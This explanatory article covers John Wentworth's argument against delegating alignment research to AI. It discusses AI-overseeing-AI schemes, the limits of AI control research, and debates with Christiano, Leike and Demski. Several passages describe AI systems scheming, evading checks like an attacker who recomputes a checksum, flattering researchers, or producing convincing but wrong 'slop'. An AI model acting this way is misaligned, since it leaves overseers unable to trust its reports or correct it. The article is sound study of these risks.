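# John Wentworth's argument that alignment research cannot simply be outsourced to AI

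## The plan to have AI do alignment research, and Wentworth's 2022 objection

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Researchers already do some of it, for instance when they train a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Aligning a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, is harder. Developers can correct a chatbot after it misbehaves, but a superintelligence with the wrong aims might not give them the chance, and its earlier behaviour might not have warned them.

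Some alignment research is empirical. For example, an experiment can test whether a certain way of training makes a model lie less often. Other alignment research is conceptual. It mainly produces arguments, definitions or framings, and no experiment or proof settles whether they are right. One conceptual question is what it would mean for an AI to follow a person's intentions in a situation that person has never thought about. People can accept a wrong answer to such a question for years without any visible failure.

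Many AI developers hope to outsource, or delegate, alignment research, meaning that AI systems would do much of it and people would judge and use the results. John Wentworth, a prominent critic of the idea, is an independent alignment researcher who publishes mostly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that host much of the field's debate. In his own work on a theory of abstraction, he wants to explain mathematically why different minds looking at the same world settle on similar high-level concepts such as "tree", partly so that people could find those concepts inside an AI.

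### The plan

Under this plan, developers would build an AI of roughly human ability, make it safe enough to use, and then have it work out how to align its more capable successors. A commenter on Wentworth's post *Godzilla Strategies* (2022) argued, with low confidence, that aligning an AI at or slightly above the human level looks much easier than aligning one of arbitrary intelligence. The human-level AI could then do alignment research directly, let people run experiments on a system much closer to the ones they are worried about, or start a training procedure in which each AI helps to train a somewhat stronger one. The commenter granted that the plan looks fragile, since people lose if the human-level AI is misaligned or if the progression to superintelligence goes wrong, but thought that a properly aligned one would be like having an alignment researcher uploaded into a computer.

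Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, had proposed something similar in 2022. He suggested that the field aim for a "minimal viable product", an AI just capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research, instead of first trying to solve the whole problem without AI help. He relied on the claim that evaluating research is easier than producing it. In July 2023 OpenAI turned the idea into a programme called Superalignment, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the problem and promised the programme a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike moved to Anthropic, another AI company, to continue the same line of work.

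### Godzilla and Mega-Godzilla

Wentworth published his objection in June 2022, a year before Superalignment. He borrowed a joke from *The Slow Winter*, a comic essay about chip designers by the computer scientist James Mickens. As transistors shrink, they make more random errors, and the essay's hero finds papers that propose using software to detect and rerun the faulty computations. He thinks this is the worst idea ever, because software barely works even when the hardware is fine. He compares it to asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorizing Japan, and says "THIS DOES NOT LEAD TO RISING PROPERTY VALUES IN TOKYO."

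In *Godzilla Strategies* Wentworth applies the joke to schemes that use one AI to make another safe. He names three, and in each he looks for the point at which people could notice a mistake and recover from it:

- One AI oversees another. People bring in the overseer because they cannot spot the relevant problems themselves. If the overseer misses a problem, they will miss it too.
- Two AIs debate each other in front of a person, who hopes to end up with a good plan because each AI has a reason to expose the flaws in the other's case. The person relies on the AIs to point out problems, so a debate that has gone wrong can look just like one that has gone well.
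- A somewhat aligned AI helps to build the next one. To catch a misaligned successor, the developers would need a good test for misalignment. If they had one, they would already have used it on the parent.

Wentworth calls such plans brittle, meaning that if anything goes wrong, everything does. He adds that nothing goes exactly to plan, especially when the plan involves powerful things that nobody understands well, which few engineers would dispute. He therefore concludes that the plans will fail, though he does not claim to know how.

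This is also why he thinks that fixing the known failure modes is not enough to make such plans work. Alignment researchers have a list of these failure modes. One AI might become much more powerful than the other. The two might cooperate without communicating, by each reasoning about what the other would do (an "acausal agreement"). Or the contest might settle into a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, that is bad for people. Wentworth considers the list useful for technical research but misleading about strategy, because people are tempted to think that a plan that deals with every item on it would probably work. He asks the reader to imagine being the mayor of Tokyo, whose researchers present elaborate safeguards for a fight between the monsters. Even if the mayor cannot think of any problem they have overlooked, Wentworth says the mayor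 should obviously not approve the fight, because the plan will fail from a problem that nobody listed.

Put like this, the argument relies heavily on intuition, and several readers objected to that. One complained that Wentworth never shows why the mayor's intuition deserves so much weight, given that many oversight techniques are less brittle than a monster fight. Another said that the same reasoning would count against any solution, like repeatedly telling an aircraft designer that the plane will be in the sky and could therefore fall out of it. Wentworth replied that there are much less brittle ways to deal with Godzilla. If people understood Godzilla's internals and psychology in detail, including what sends him into a frenzy, what puts him to sleep, and how far tests on small lizards carry over to him, they would have fallback options when something went wrong. A reader protested that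 this took back the message of the post. Wentworth answered that what matters is whether people understand the thing a clever method is controlling. That position is more defensible than the one in the post, and it means that whether a particular scheme is acceptable depends on how well people understand the AI involved.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Engineers commenting on *Godzilla Strategies* pointed out that Mickens's joke is false about computers. One worked for a company whose storage products use checksums (short summaries of data that reveal when a copy has changed) and spread data over several drives so that it survives the loss of one. According to this commenter, error correction has become so good that each generation of storage technology can use hardware with higher error rates than the last. This raises the question of whether safe AI could be built from unreliable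 AI in the same way.

Wentworth answered that error correction rests on very well understood theory dating back to Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming. Ordinary server memory, for example, adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which provably lets the hardware correct any single wrong bit and detect any two. The number of check bits grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Wentworth wrote that he would be far more optimistic about having one AI oversee another if alignment had a theory that solid.

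A second engineer made the case with probabilities. If an AI fails with probability *p* and its overseer fails with probability *q*, both fail together with probability *p* × *q*. If each probability is 10%, the risk drops from 10% to 1%. But this only holds if the failures are independent. Otherwise, the risk is *p* times the probability that the overseer fails given that the AI has failed, and if the same circumstances cause both to fail, the risk stays close to 10%. Wentworth expects failures to be highly correlated. He has in mind a system that begins to reason in a new way as it grows more capable, which would make many AI-based detectors unreliable at once, even if no AI were deceiving anybody.

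Another commenter raised the possibility that an AI would deliberately evade checks. A checksum catches a randomly flipped bit but does not protect against an attacker who changes the data and recomputes the checksum to match. A misaligned AI would be more like the attacker, which makes this a problem of security rather than ordinary reliability. In a separate comment, a former Google engineer defended the record of such systems but conceded that they do not work the first time and that engineers keep having to fix failures they had not foreseen. Large data centres can tolerate failures while engineers learn from them, but it is disputed whether AI developers can do the same.

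### Competition, and the chain of policemen

Another objection was that, in everyday politics and economics, weaker parties routinely do better when stronger ones compete for their approval. Customers gain from rival companies, for example, and small states get better treatment when several superpowers want their allegiance. The commenter who raised this also argued that the analogy was flawed, because having AIs check each other need not add a monster. The choice may be between two copies of monster A and one each of A and B, and in the second case people can reward whichever is more helpful.

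Wentworth replied that human efforts hardly matter in the Godzilla films, and that human support would be worth too little to an AI for it to bother avoiding harm to people. He expects this to hold soon after AI reaches human level. Training an AI costs far more than running it, so its owners can run many copies cheaply, and he thinks the advantages in scale, learning and coordination would quickly make people strategically irrelevant. His reply is stronger for AIs that already act as independent powers than for AIs still in training. During training, developers choose between versions, and as another commenter noted, current methods already select for responses that human raters prefer, though that influence may not last.

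Defenders of gradual plans thought Wentworth had started from the wrong end. One of them wrote that a sensible plan starts with a Tokyo policeman, a roughly human figure with whom people can reach an understanding, rather than with Godzilla. The policeman helps create a slightly more powerful policeman who does what the first one wants, and each new policeman repeats the process. Either this produces a very powerful police force that is still on the public's side, or one of the policemen reports that the next generation would be a real Godzilla and that he does not know how to avoid it.

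Wentworth thinks a chain of a hundred creatures, each trying to control the next, is worse than the original plan because it can break in a hundred places. Arithmetic supports him up to a point. If each link holds 99% of the time and failures are independent, all hundred hold only about 37% of the time. His critic answered that there could be many interlinked chains, so that the city survives one corrupt officer, but this also assumes that failures are mostly independent. Wentworth did not respond to the other half of the proposal, the policeman who stops and gives a warning. That seems the most promising part, but it requires an AI that notices the danger and reports it honestly.

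### What Wentworth does and does not object to

Perhaps the most obvious reply is that having Godzilla fight Mega-Godzilla is better than leaving Mega-Godzilla unopposed. Wentworth answered that Tokyo still gets destroyed. One reader objected that Wentworth was considering only the worst case, and should ask instead whether adding the overseer makes destruction less likely.

The storage engineer proposed a concrete version of that idea, an overseer that can only shut the other AI off and so cannot rampage. If it fails, people are no worse off than without it, and if it works, they have a stopped AI to examine. The engineer admitted two drawbacks. Repeated use might train new AIs to evade the overseer, and people might take more risks because they trusted it.

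Wentworth did not dispute the off switch. He explained that he objected mostly to plans whose main way of achieving alignment is to have one AI protect people from another, such as most of the schemes in a well-known survey of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. He also noted that extra safeguards help only if they do not themselves raise the chance of failure. He thought an overseer scheme might have a decent chance if people had excellent interpretability tools, which let them read what a neural network is computing. But the safety would then come from the tools, and people could probably do without the overseer. Elsewhere in the comments he restated his thesis that Godzilla plans are brittle *by default* and that some other part of the plan has to do the hard part of alignment.

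Wentworth's larger concession was that using AIs as research assistants "is basically not a Godzilla plan", because a human in the loop can catch the errors. That approach has its own problems, but the usual brittleness does not really apply. The objection in *Godzilla Strategies* therefore covers only part of the plan to outsource alignment research. It applies where developers let one AI build or vouch for the next, and much less where people can check an AI's results.

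In August 2022 Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works on AI risk, summarised a conversation with Wentworth about how much such assistants could achieve. Lifland noted that Wentworth was speaking off the cuff and does not always endorse such remarks on reflection. Lifland was most optimistic about using weaker AIs to align stronger ones, and said researchers were in a sense already doing so. Every Google search used BERT, a language model, and the research organisation Ought was considering a GPT-3-aided version of Elicit, its literature-search tool, for alignment papers. Wentworth agreed that weak AIs can help somewhat, but doubted that AIs which are not yet dangerous could help enough.

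Lifland thought it decently likely that such AIs could contribute at least half of the productivity in alignment research, which would double the output. Wentworth replied that doubling it would almost certainly not determine whether alignment gets solved, because people will either solve it or miss by a factor of more than ten. If AI contributes a share *s* of all output and people keep working as before, total output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), so a share of 50% gives a factor of 2, and it takes 90% to reach 10. This calculation assumes that the AI's share is as sound as the human share. Wentworth attacked that assumption in 2023, when he argued that people who do not understand a problem cannot tell good research on it from bad. Lifland accepted the point about doubling, but said that a share of 90% or more did not feel that crazy to him, though he gave it less than even odds. He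 was also less hopeful than Wentworth about the alternatives, so even a poor bet on AI assistance still looked fairly good to him. Wentworth agreed that they differed on these points.

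## Wentworth's main argument: people cannot recognise good research in a field they do not understand

In *Godzilla Strategies* Wentworth accepted AIs as research assistants because a person in the loop can catch their errors. Nine months later, in March 2023, he argued that the person will often miss those errors. His post *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* opens with *The Expert*, a comic video in which a client asks for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert spends a minute explaining that nobody can draw them, and the client replies, "So in principle, this is possible." Even three mutually perpendicular lines are impossible on a flat sheet, because any line perpendicular to the first is parallel to the second.

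Wentworth takes the terms "client" and "expert" from the video. The client commissions intellectual work, and the expert, who may be a person or an AI, does it. If the client is lucky, the expert knows what she needs and ignores the incoherent parts of her request. Otherwise, the expert may hide the problems and deliver something that looks right, which Wentworth presumes is a lucrative strategy. Even an honest expert may guess wrongly what the client wants, or both may believe they have understood each other when neither has.

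### The argument in five premises

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. When people commission intellectual work that they could not do themselves, their own ignorance is usually what limits the result.
2. It takes some expertise to tell a real expert from a charlatan or a confident fool, so a non-expert cannot reliably hire one.
3. Prompting or training an AI is a choice of the same kind, so a non-expert cannot reliably pick out or reward expert thinking in a model.
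4. A client who fails in this way usually does not notice, and so cannot repair the failure by trial and error.
5. When it comes to aligning a superintelligence, people are very ignorant clients.

Wentworth concludes that making the AI a better expert does little to solve the main problem, and that people who hope to delegate alignment research should first improve their own understanding. He expects the first premise to hold, based on how outsourcing tends to go. Critics think he underestimates how much easier it is to check work than to produce it.

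He supports the second premise with an example from the essayist and programmer Paul Graham. Graham wrote that American car companies cannot get beautiful cars just by hiring a great designer, because managers with bad taste cannot recognise one. The designer's portfolio does not help them, and awards and previous jobs mostly reflect fashion and connections. Many fields offer better evidence than design. A patient who knows no medicine can still compare surgeons by how many of their patients survive. But nobody has ever aligned a superintelligence, so a client has no such record. This makes the premise more plausible for alignment than for most work that people hire experts to do.

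The third premise applies this to language models. A model trained on internet text can continue a prompt in the manner of many different writers, and whoever writes the prompt in effect hires one of them. Someone who cannot tell an expert from an impostor will not be able to tell the model's imitations of the two apart either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same problem, because it trains a model toward outputs that human raters prefer. If a sound argument and a subtly wrong one look equally good to the raters, both get the same reward, so training does not favour the sound one.

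### A failure without a lie

Wentworth's main example involves GPT-3, an early language model that continued whatever text it was given. The model has suggested a course of action, and somebody asks it whether people who follow the suggestion will "be happy with the outcomes". The model predicts what text would follow that question on the internet. A colleague looks inside the model with interpretability tools and correctly reports that this is all it is doing. The boss is relieved that the model is not trying to deceive them and decides to trust its answer. Neither notices that the answer has no particular connection with whether people will be happy.

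He compares this to feeling safe because a node labelled "will_kill_humans" in an old-fashioned symbolic AI is set to 99% false, even though the label is only a name that a programmer chose.

Today's chatbots are trained to answer questions, so the example is dated. Wentworth never expected this exact failure. He guessed that at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment would spot the mistake, and he expected real failures to be subtler. He also noted that in a large organisation, people who know better may not realise that nobody else is checking. The example still shows that an honest answer is not necessarily a correct one, since the colleague's test for deception worked perfectly but the boss drew the wrong conclusion from it.

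The example also shows why Wentworth thinks trial and error will not help. Engineers improve a product by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, but the boss sees nothing wrong. Wentworth calls the problem "inherently unsolvable by iteration", which is a stronger claim than his premises support. He grants in the same passage that clients sometimes notice when outsourcing has failed, and those clients can try again. The conclusion holds only for failures that stay hidden until it is too late to fix them.

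### Better interfaces and better clients

When users keep making the same mistake, the design is often at fault. Wentworth retells a story about an aircraft with identical, side-by-side levers for the flaps and landing gear. Pilots kept accidentally retracting the landing gear when they were coming in to land, until somebody put a little rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. An AI's interface could also be designed to prevent some errors. It could look less like a chat with a person, or introduce each reply with "The mysterious pile of tensors says:" to remind users that the words need not match reality. (Tensors are the arrays of numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned.) Wentworth does not think these ideas are very good, but he thinks interface design could add a fair amount of value.

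Wentworth sees two limits to what a better interface can do. Some ideas make sense only to a person who has already learned several others, and no interface removes the need to learn them. The larger problem is that the designer has to know which mistakes to prevent. Somebody had to understand why the pilots were crashing before anyone could think of the rubber wheel. In alignment, the designer would need to be an expert in the field or work closely with one, in addition to knowing how to design interfaces.

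A later reviewer of the post considered training the AI to explain its answers in the way most useful to its audience. The reviewer's concerns were that developers who are amateurs at alignment cannot test whether such training carries over to alignment research, and that a reckless company could consult its own AI and get reckless plans back. Still, the reviewer thought a sufficiently cautious developer might benefit from delegation by moving one step at a time and thinking at length about each proposal. That developer would also need strong guards against deception by an AI cleverer than its users, and nobody yet knows how to build such guards.

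Wentworth's preferred remedy is for the client to learn more. He expects this to "degrade well", meaning that partial knowledge brings partial benefits. The boss in his example would have been more likely to catch the error after thinking about ways alignment can fail other than deception, though still not likely enough for comfort. Wentworth advises people who want an AI to align a much smarter successor to study that problem, rather than tricks that most researchers expect to stop working once AI becomes reasonably intelligent. People who have worked on the hard parts will know what to ask the AI and which failures to look for. They will also understand if the AI tells them that their request makes no sense, which the client in the video could not.

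Wentworth does not think studying will make anyone a real expert soon, because there are no superhuman systems to learn from, and by the time there are it will probably be too late. He argues for studying anyway, using an analogy from programming. When one slow step holds up a whole program, a small improvement to that step helps more than a large improvement anywhere else.

Readers asked why this counts against delegation in particular, since people who cannot recognise a good idea would have the same problem with research done entirely by people. The answer in the comments was that human expertise can grow, and that as it does, people can judge more of an AI's work. The argument is therefore a reason to study alignment before delegating it, and leaves open how much people could delegate afterwards.

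Another proposal in the discussion was that people who cannot check a solution might still be able to check a proposed method for checking solutions. The reply was to imagine the client in the video hiring someone to work out how to verify the seven lines, and then trying to verify that person's plan, all without learning any geometry. She would do better to try drawing some lines herself.

### Slop rather than scheming

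In January 2025 Wentworth turned the argument into a forecast. *The Case Against AI Control Research* describes what he considers the median path to disaster, which involves slop, or AI output that looks sound but is wrong in ways its reader has trouble detecting. Much safety research concentrates on scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues aims its developers did not intend. Wentworth thought 2% to 20% was a sensible probability for successful scheming by the first AIs that can greatly speed up research, and he believed most of the danger came from other problems.

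In his account, a company builds such an AI, of roughly human ability, and its alignment team asks it how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces slop, which looks fine at first glance. The team cannot test the proposal on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's life, and its members have little intuition for the problem because they have only worked on current systems. They conclude that they have solved it. The company applies the supposed solution and lets the AI improve itself further. By the time anyone discovers the mistake, if anyone does, the resulting AI is too powerful to correct.

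Nobody in this story lies, and the AI has no hidden aims. It is the 2023 argument with a company as the client, and several of the variants Wentworth lists make the link plainer:

- The AI flatters the team. It comes up with clever arguments that the researchers' favourite ideas will work, and they believe it.
- The researchers ask the AI to attack its own proposal or to prove that it will work. They get arguments that sound good to them but contain subtle and lethal loopholes, because it is much easier to find an argument that convinces these particular people than to solve the problem.
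- Someone examines the AI and finds that it is not scheming, which says nothing about whether its solution is right.
- A researcher designs a test to tell real solutions from slop, but the test measures something else, as tests often do in fields that nobody understands deeply.

In other variants, the failure is organisational. The company's leaders may never ask the alignment team for help, want its help only for show, or adopt a simplified version of its proposal that does not work. A commenter objected that these are failures of leadership, which no technical research can fix. Wentworth replied that in a well-understood field such as electrical engineering, it is far easier for companies to coordinate around the technical knowledge and for regulators to write rules based on it. That may be true of leaders who want to get things right, but it does not explain how better theory would help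 with those who only want to look safe.

Real development would probably pass through several generations of AI between the first useful one and a superintelligence. Wentworth argues that these extra steps don't make the problem easier. The last generation before superintelligence has to solve the alignment of superintelligence. The generation before that has to get its successor to actually solve the problem, not just keep it from harming anyone, and so on back to the people who start the chain. The policemen in the debate over *Godzilla Strategies* could fail by turning corrupt, but this chain can fail even if every AI in it is honest, because one of them may pass on a plausible mistake. Another commenter replied that people need only build successors at least as trustworthy as humans, which is notably easier than aligning a superintelligence, and can then leave the rest to them. This helps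 only if people can tell that the successors are trustworthy.

### Why would a sloppy AI be able to improve itself?

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, found the slop path plausible, partly from his own experience. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) he describes asking language models for help with technical problems and getting proofs that looked right but assumed, somewhere in the middle, what they were meant to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while. OpenAI's o1 seemed better mainly because its errors took him longer to find. He concluded that the models were much more likely to produce a convincing answer than a correct one when the two conflicted.

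Those models are now old, and AI has become far better at mathematics. Mathematics might escape the problem because a computer can check proofs, which it cannot do for conceptual alignment research. When a colleague predicted that a coming model would write proofs with flaws too subtle for Demski to catch, Demski replied that he could ask for a computer-checkable version and count it as a failure if the model could not supply one.

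A commenter on Demski's post objected that if the AI's safety ideas sound good but do not work, its ideas for improving itself should have the same flaw, so the dangerous superintelligence should never arrive. Demski replied that developers can quickly test the immediate effects of a change to an AI, so they discard the changes that do nothing and keep the ones that seem to work, including some that cause trouble much later. He had seen a similar delay when a software developer tried a tool that was supposed to build whole applications from a prompt. It seemed like magic on the first simple examples, but the developer's excitement faded over the next few hours. Demski expects better tools to lengthen that delay from hours to months or years.

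The same commenter doubted that slop was so much to blame. Some people already believe, wrongly in the commenter's view, that they know how to align a superintelligence, without any AI having persuaded them. The commenter argued that an AI that answered "I don't know" would leave the problem unsolved, and companies would go ahead anyway. Demski conceded that his position depends partly on companies caring about their own AI's assessment of whether it is safe to proceed. If they do care, an honest "I don't know" could stop them, whereas slop would reassure them.

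### The disagreement over scheming

Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of research on containing AIs that may be scheming, called Wentworth's post a reasonable account of that work's limits, but still thought that preventing early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research was important enough to deserve a substantial share of safety work. About eight months later, Wentworth commented that the two had identified a crux but had not debated it. He expects scheming by early AIs to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth had also written that if slop and scheming both stayed near their early 2025 levels, slop would be by far the bigger barrier to using AI on alignment. The two problems can compound each other, since an AI that wanted to mislead its developers could produce slop on purpose.

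Wentworth still held this view at the end of 2025. In that year's update to *The Plan*, his annual account of his research programme, he accepts that researchers will have to outsource some of the work if powerful AI arrives soon. Even then, he expects human understanding to remain the main bottleneck. People will need it, for example, to tell slop from progress. He therefore intends to keep working on the foundations, chiefly his theory of abstraction, until very late. How much this helps depends on how fast the understanding comes. One reader of the update complained that he seemed to be making little progress by the standard of his own earlier forecasts, and suspected that the theory was too simple to be useful.

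### How much depends on the reviewer

An invented example, not Wentworth's own, shows why the reviewer's skill matters. If an AI writes 1,000 alignment papers, 5% of them good, a reviewer who accepts 90% of the good papers and 60% of the bad ones will accept 45 good papers and 570 bad ones. Only about 7% of the accepted papers are good. If the AI writes 10,000 papers instead, the reviewer accepts 450 good ones and 5,700 bad ones, and the share is still about 7%. The extra good papers are useful if a later test can pick them out. Without such a test, a developer who acts on an accepted paper is as likely to be wrong as before.

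Review multiplies the odds that a paper is good by *a*/*b*, where *a* is the fraction of good papers that the reviewer accepts and *b* is the fraction of bad ones. The first reviewer's ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into 1.5 to 19. A reviewer who understood the field better, and still accepted 90% of the good papers but only 10% of the bad ones, would have a ratio of 9, and about 32% of the accepted papers would be good. Wentworth hopes for this kind of gain when he tells people to study the hard parts of alignment.

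But the result also depends on the share of the AI's papers that are good. If the first, weak reviewer stays and the AI improves until half of its papers are good, 60% of the accepted papers will be good, a bigger gain than the better reviewer brought. An ignorant client can do fairly well with a good enough expert, so Wentworth's argument also needs the premise that training cannot make an AI much better at alignment research without a reliable judge of that research.

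He defends something close to this in the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*. He argues that when work is hard to verify, the people who rate it have systematic and predictable biases, and an output that appeals to those biases can score higher than a good one. Training on their ratings then selects for slop. In the example, suppose the reviewer accepts 90% of the bad papers and only 60% of the good ones. Even if half the papers submitted were good, only 40% of the accepted ones would be, and an AI trained on the reviewer's verdicts would learn to write more bad papers. Wentworth also doesn't think that raw ability solves the problem. A very capable language model might write excellent alignment research in response to one prompt and slop in response to another, because the second prompt led it to imitate less competent people, and its training may not push it to do better.

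Even if people cannot recognise good alignment research, an AI might learn good research habits in fields with checkable answers and apply them to alignment. Wentworth expects those habits not to carry over.

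## The case for delegating: checking work is easier than producing it

Advocates of delegation argue that checking an idea (verification) is usually easier than coming up with it (generation), so they expect people to recognise good alignment research even when they could not have done it themselves. Jan Leike relied on this in his 2022 proposal, writing that he finds it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to think of a good one. He asked what the best of 100 ideas, or of a million, from a future language model would look like.

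In a talk called *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives an example from programming. If an AI writes a large program, people will miss many of its bugs. But if a second AI points out a possible bug, a person can judge whether it is real far more easily than they could have found it. People could check alignment research similarly, by having AIs criticise it and then judging the criticisms.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and later founded the Alignment Research Center, holds a similar view. He and Wentworth debated it in 2022 in response to Leike's proposal. Wentworth objected that developers who select ideas that look promising to a reviewer also select ideas that fool the reviewer. Christiano thought the size of this problem depends on the field. He said that recognising good work is much easier than producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, but not much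 easier in some fields that depend entirely on complicated judgements. He placed alignment somewhere in between. Wentworth replied that work in the first group of fields is easy to check because researchers there have precise definitions of what they study, which alignment still lacks. Christiano answered that recognising a good definition is also easier than finding one.

Wentworth then tried a counting argument. Of all the possible ten-page documents that a reviewer would accept as good alignment proposals, he expects only an exponentially small share to be good, because actually being good is a demanding extra condition. Christiano pointed out that this would apply equally to proposals by human authors, and that it ignores the reviewer's skill. Wentworth replied that human authors can examine their own reasoning as well as the result. The argument shows that many convincing but wrong proposals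 exist, but an AI does not pick proposals at random. It works only if training pushes the AI toward convincing proposals much harder than toward correct ones.

Leike added that people can reject most good proposals without much loss, because an AI can always produce more. They mainly need to avoid accepting bad ones. Suppose a reviewer gets 1,000 AI-written papers, of which 50 are good. If the reviewer accepts 10% of the good papers and 0.1% of the bad ones, about five good papers and one bad one get through. Leike doubted that people could be this strict without help, and put more hope in reviewers who use AI to find flaws.

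### Household goods and NP

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth tries to trace most of his disagreement with Christiano to one belief. His best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to check. Wentworth writes that if he believed this too, delegating alignment research to AI would make total sense to him.

Wentworth's evidence against this claim comes from objects in his own house. He expects that if he researched a random one in depth, such as his keyboard, water bottle or refrigerator, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and that he would have paid to fix. For example, a badly positioned desk and screen can make his neck sore, but the pain comes much later and he has to work out the cause. Because buyers do not notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects AI-produced alignment research to have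 flaws of the same kind.

One reader had the opposite experience, mostly discovering clever features he had not appreciated when he looked into popular products. Others pointed out that they can tell whether a pepper grinder works without knowing how to make one. Wentworth agreed that people can easily outsource whatever they can easily check, but said this rarely covers everything they care about.

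People often support the claim that checking is easier with an idea from computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of computational problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A completed sudoku, for instance, is easy to check even if the puzzle was hard to solve. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are much harder to solve than to check. Wentworth agrees, though he gives a 10–15% chance that they are wrong. But NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it cannot show that most problems have such solutions.

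Wentworth also gives the counterexample that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. A commenter replied that a client can reject any program that is not obviously fine and ask for a clearer one. Wentworth answered that a programmer who wants to fool the client will look for programs that only seem obviously fine. The commenter thought somebody else could then point out the trick, as the second AI does in Leike's example. Wentworth was less sure, because he took the unreliability of jury trials as a sign that jurors may be unable to confirm the real flaws that lawyers point out in each other's arguments.

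Wentworth argues that most real problems lie outside NP. For example, he could not write down a test for which refrigerator best serves his long-term values. If 100 workers each make one part of a product and it fails, a worker may never learn whether their part caused the failure. Another reader objected that nobody has stated such problems precisely enough for complexity theory to apply to them. That seems right, so neither side can settle the matter with mathematics.

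### The air conditioner test

Wentworth and Christiano had already argued over a real product. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Wentworth complained about an air conditioner with an average Amazon rating of 4.7 out of 5 stars. It stands in the room and blows hot air out of the window through a single hose. That air comes from the room, so warm air from outside seeps in to replace it. A second hose would let the machine use outdoor air to carry the heat away. Wentworth thought buyers would gladly pay for the second hose if they understood the problem.

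Christiano thought the single hose wasted only about 25–30% of the cooling. He cited official efficiency ratings and a test by the review site Wirecutter, which found little difference between one hose and two. Wentworth pointed out that Wirecutter had measured the temperature only within six feet of the machine, and that the official ratings gave 80% of their weight to conditions in which it was only 3°F warmer outside than inside.

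Before running his own test, Wentworth announced it in *Preregistration* (2022). He would cool a bedroom of about 250 square feet on a hot day using his single-hose air conditioner, with and without a second hose made of cardboard. He would use thermometers around the room to measure how much cooler it was than the air outside. He was about 90% confident that this temperature difference would be at least 50% greater with two hoses, and his median guess was that it would double. Christiano expected an increase of 33–43%.

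Both of them guessed too high. According to *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022), the second hose increased the difference by 10% with the fan on low (from 20.6°F to 22.7°F) and by 19% with the fan on high (from 18.7°F to 22.2°F). But the room was 13.1°F cooler than outside even with the machine off, perhaps because the neighbouring rooms were cool. Wentworth concluded that his chosen measure had not captured the machine's effect.

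He then compared the indoor temperatures with those in the test with the machine off. By that measure, with the fan on high, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, about twice as much. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had not planned it. The result also depends heavily on the baseline. He ran the test with the machine off in the evening, when it was a few degrees cooler outside. Subtracting 13.1°F from each indoor–outdoor difference instead gives 5.6°F and 9.1°F with the fan on high, a gain of about 60%. With the fan on low, the gain is about 30%.

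Christiano's estimate had come from a formula for the share of the cooling that the incoming air undoes:

(outside temperature − inside temperature) / (exhaust temperature − inside temperature)

Christiano had guessed that the exhaust would be about 130°F, but with one hose it was only 98–100°F. With the measured temperatures, his formula implied that a second hose would improve the result by 75–180%, which fits Wentworth's guess. Christiano replied that he had also overlooked a factor that roughly halves the loss. After allowing for humidity, he settled on a loss of 35–40%, which means two hoses would cool about 54–67% more than one. The two had moved closer on the physics, though Christiano said the experiment itself had not meaningfully changed his best guess.

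They still disagreed about buyers. Wentworth noted that a hose costs about $20, while the machine costs $300–500. An engineer in the comments replied that manufacturers also have to consider factors such as box sizes and price points. He added that the single-hose machine had done its job, since it had cooled the room to about 66°F, below the comfortable range. A reader in the Netherlands found that only 3 of the 694 models on a large Dutch shopping site had two hoses. He thought the market was giving people there what they wanted, since they need cooling on only a few days a year. Wentworth could answer that the same figure shows how few buyers notice the problem.

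We can therefore learn little from the test about whether hidden flaws are common. Wentworth had chosen the example because it suited his case, and admitted beforehand that even a clear win would be weak evidence for his general view. But checking can clearly be hard, since two careful people with thermometers could not agree on the quality of a simple machine, partly because the obvious measurement measured the wrong thing. Christiano, however, connected his own mistake with his view that verification is easier than generation, because he had failed to think of an important factor but could understand it once a commenter explained it.

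### "Easier" does not mean "easy"

Several readers of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* thought Wentworth had misunderstood Christiano's view. Mark Xu, a colleague of Christiano's at the Alignment Research Center, wrote that Christiano does not think checking is generally easy. Xu's example was that Christiano considers it hard to tell whether a job candidate is good, and hires with that in mind. Christiano's comments in 2022 support Xu's account. He warned that people might find it very hard to oversee alignment research done by AI because they could not tell what counted as progress. He also said that becoming good at alignment themselves would help, which is close to Wentworth's own advice.

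Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Wentworth was attacking a different claim from "verification is easier than generation." That claim compares two tasks, and both may be hard. Hidden flaws in a refrigerator count against it only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaws.

Shah's own case for delegation hardly depends on checking being easy. Suppose people have AIs twice as smart as themselves and need to align AIs four times as smart. If the first AIs are misaligned, more research by humans alone probably won't save them. If the first AIs are aligned, people surely have a better chance with their help. This is a good argument for using aligned AIs, but people still have to judge the results. Wentworth argued in his posts on slop that an AI with no bad intentions can still give its users a wrong solution that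 they believe.

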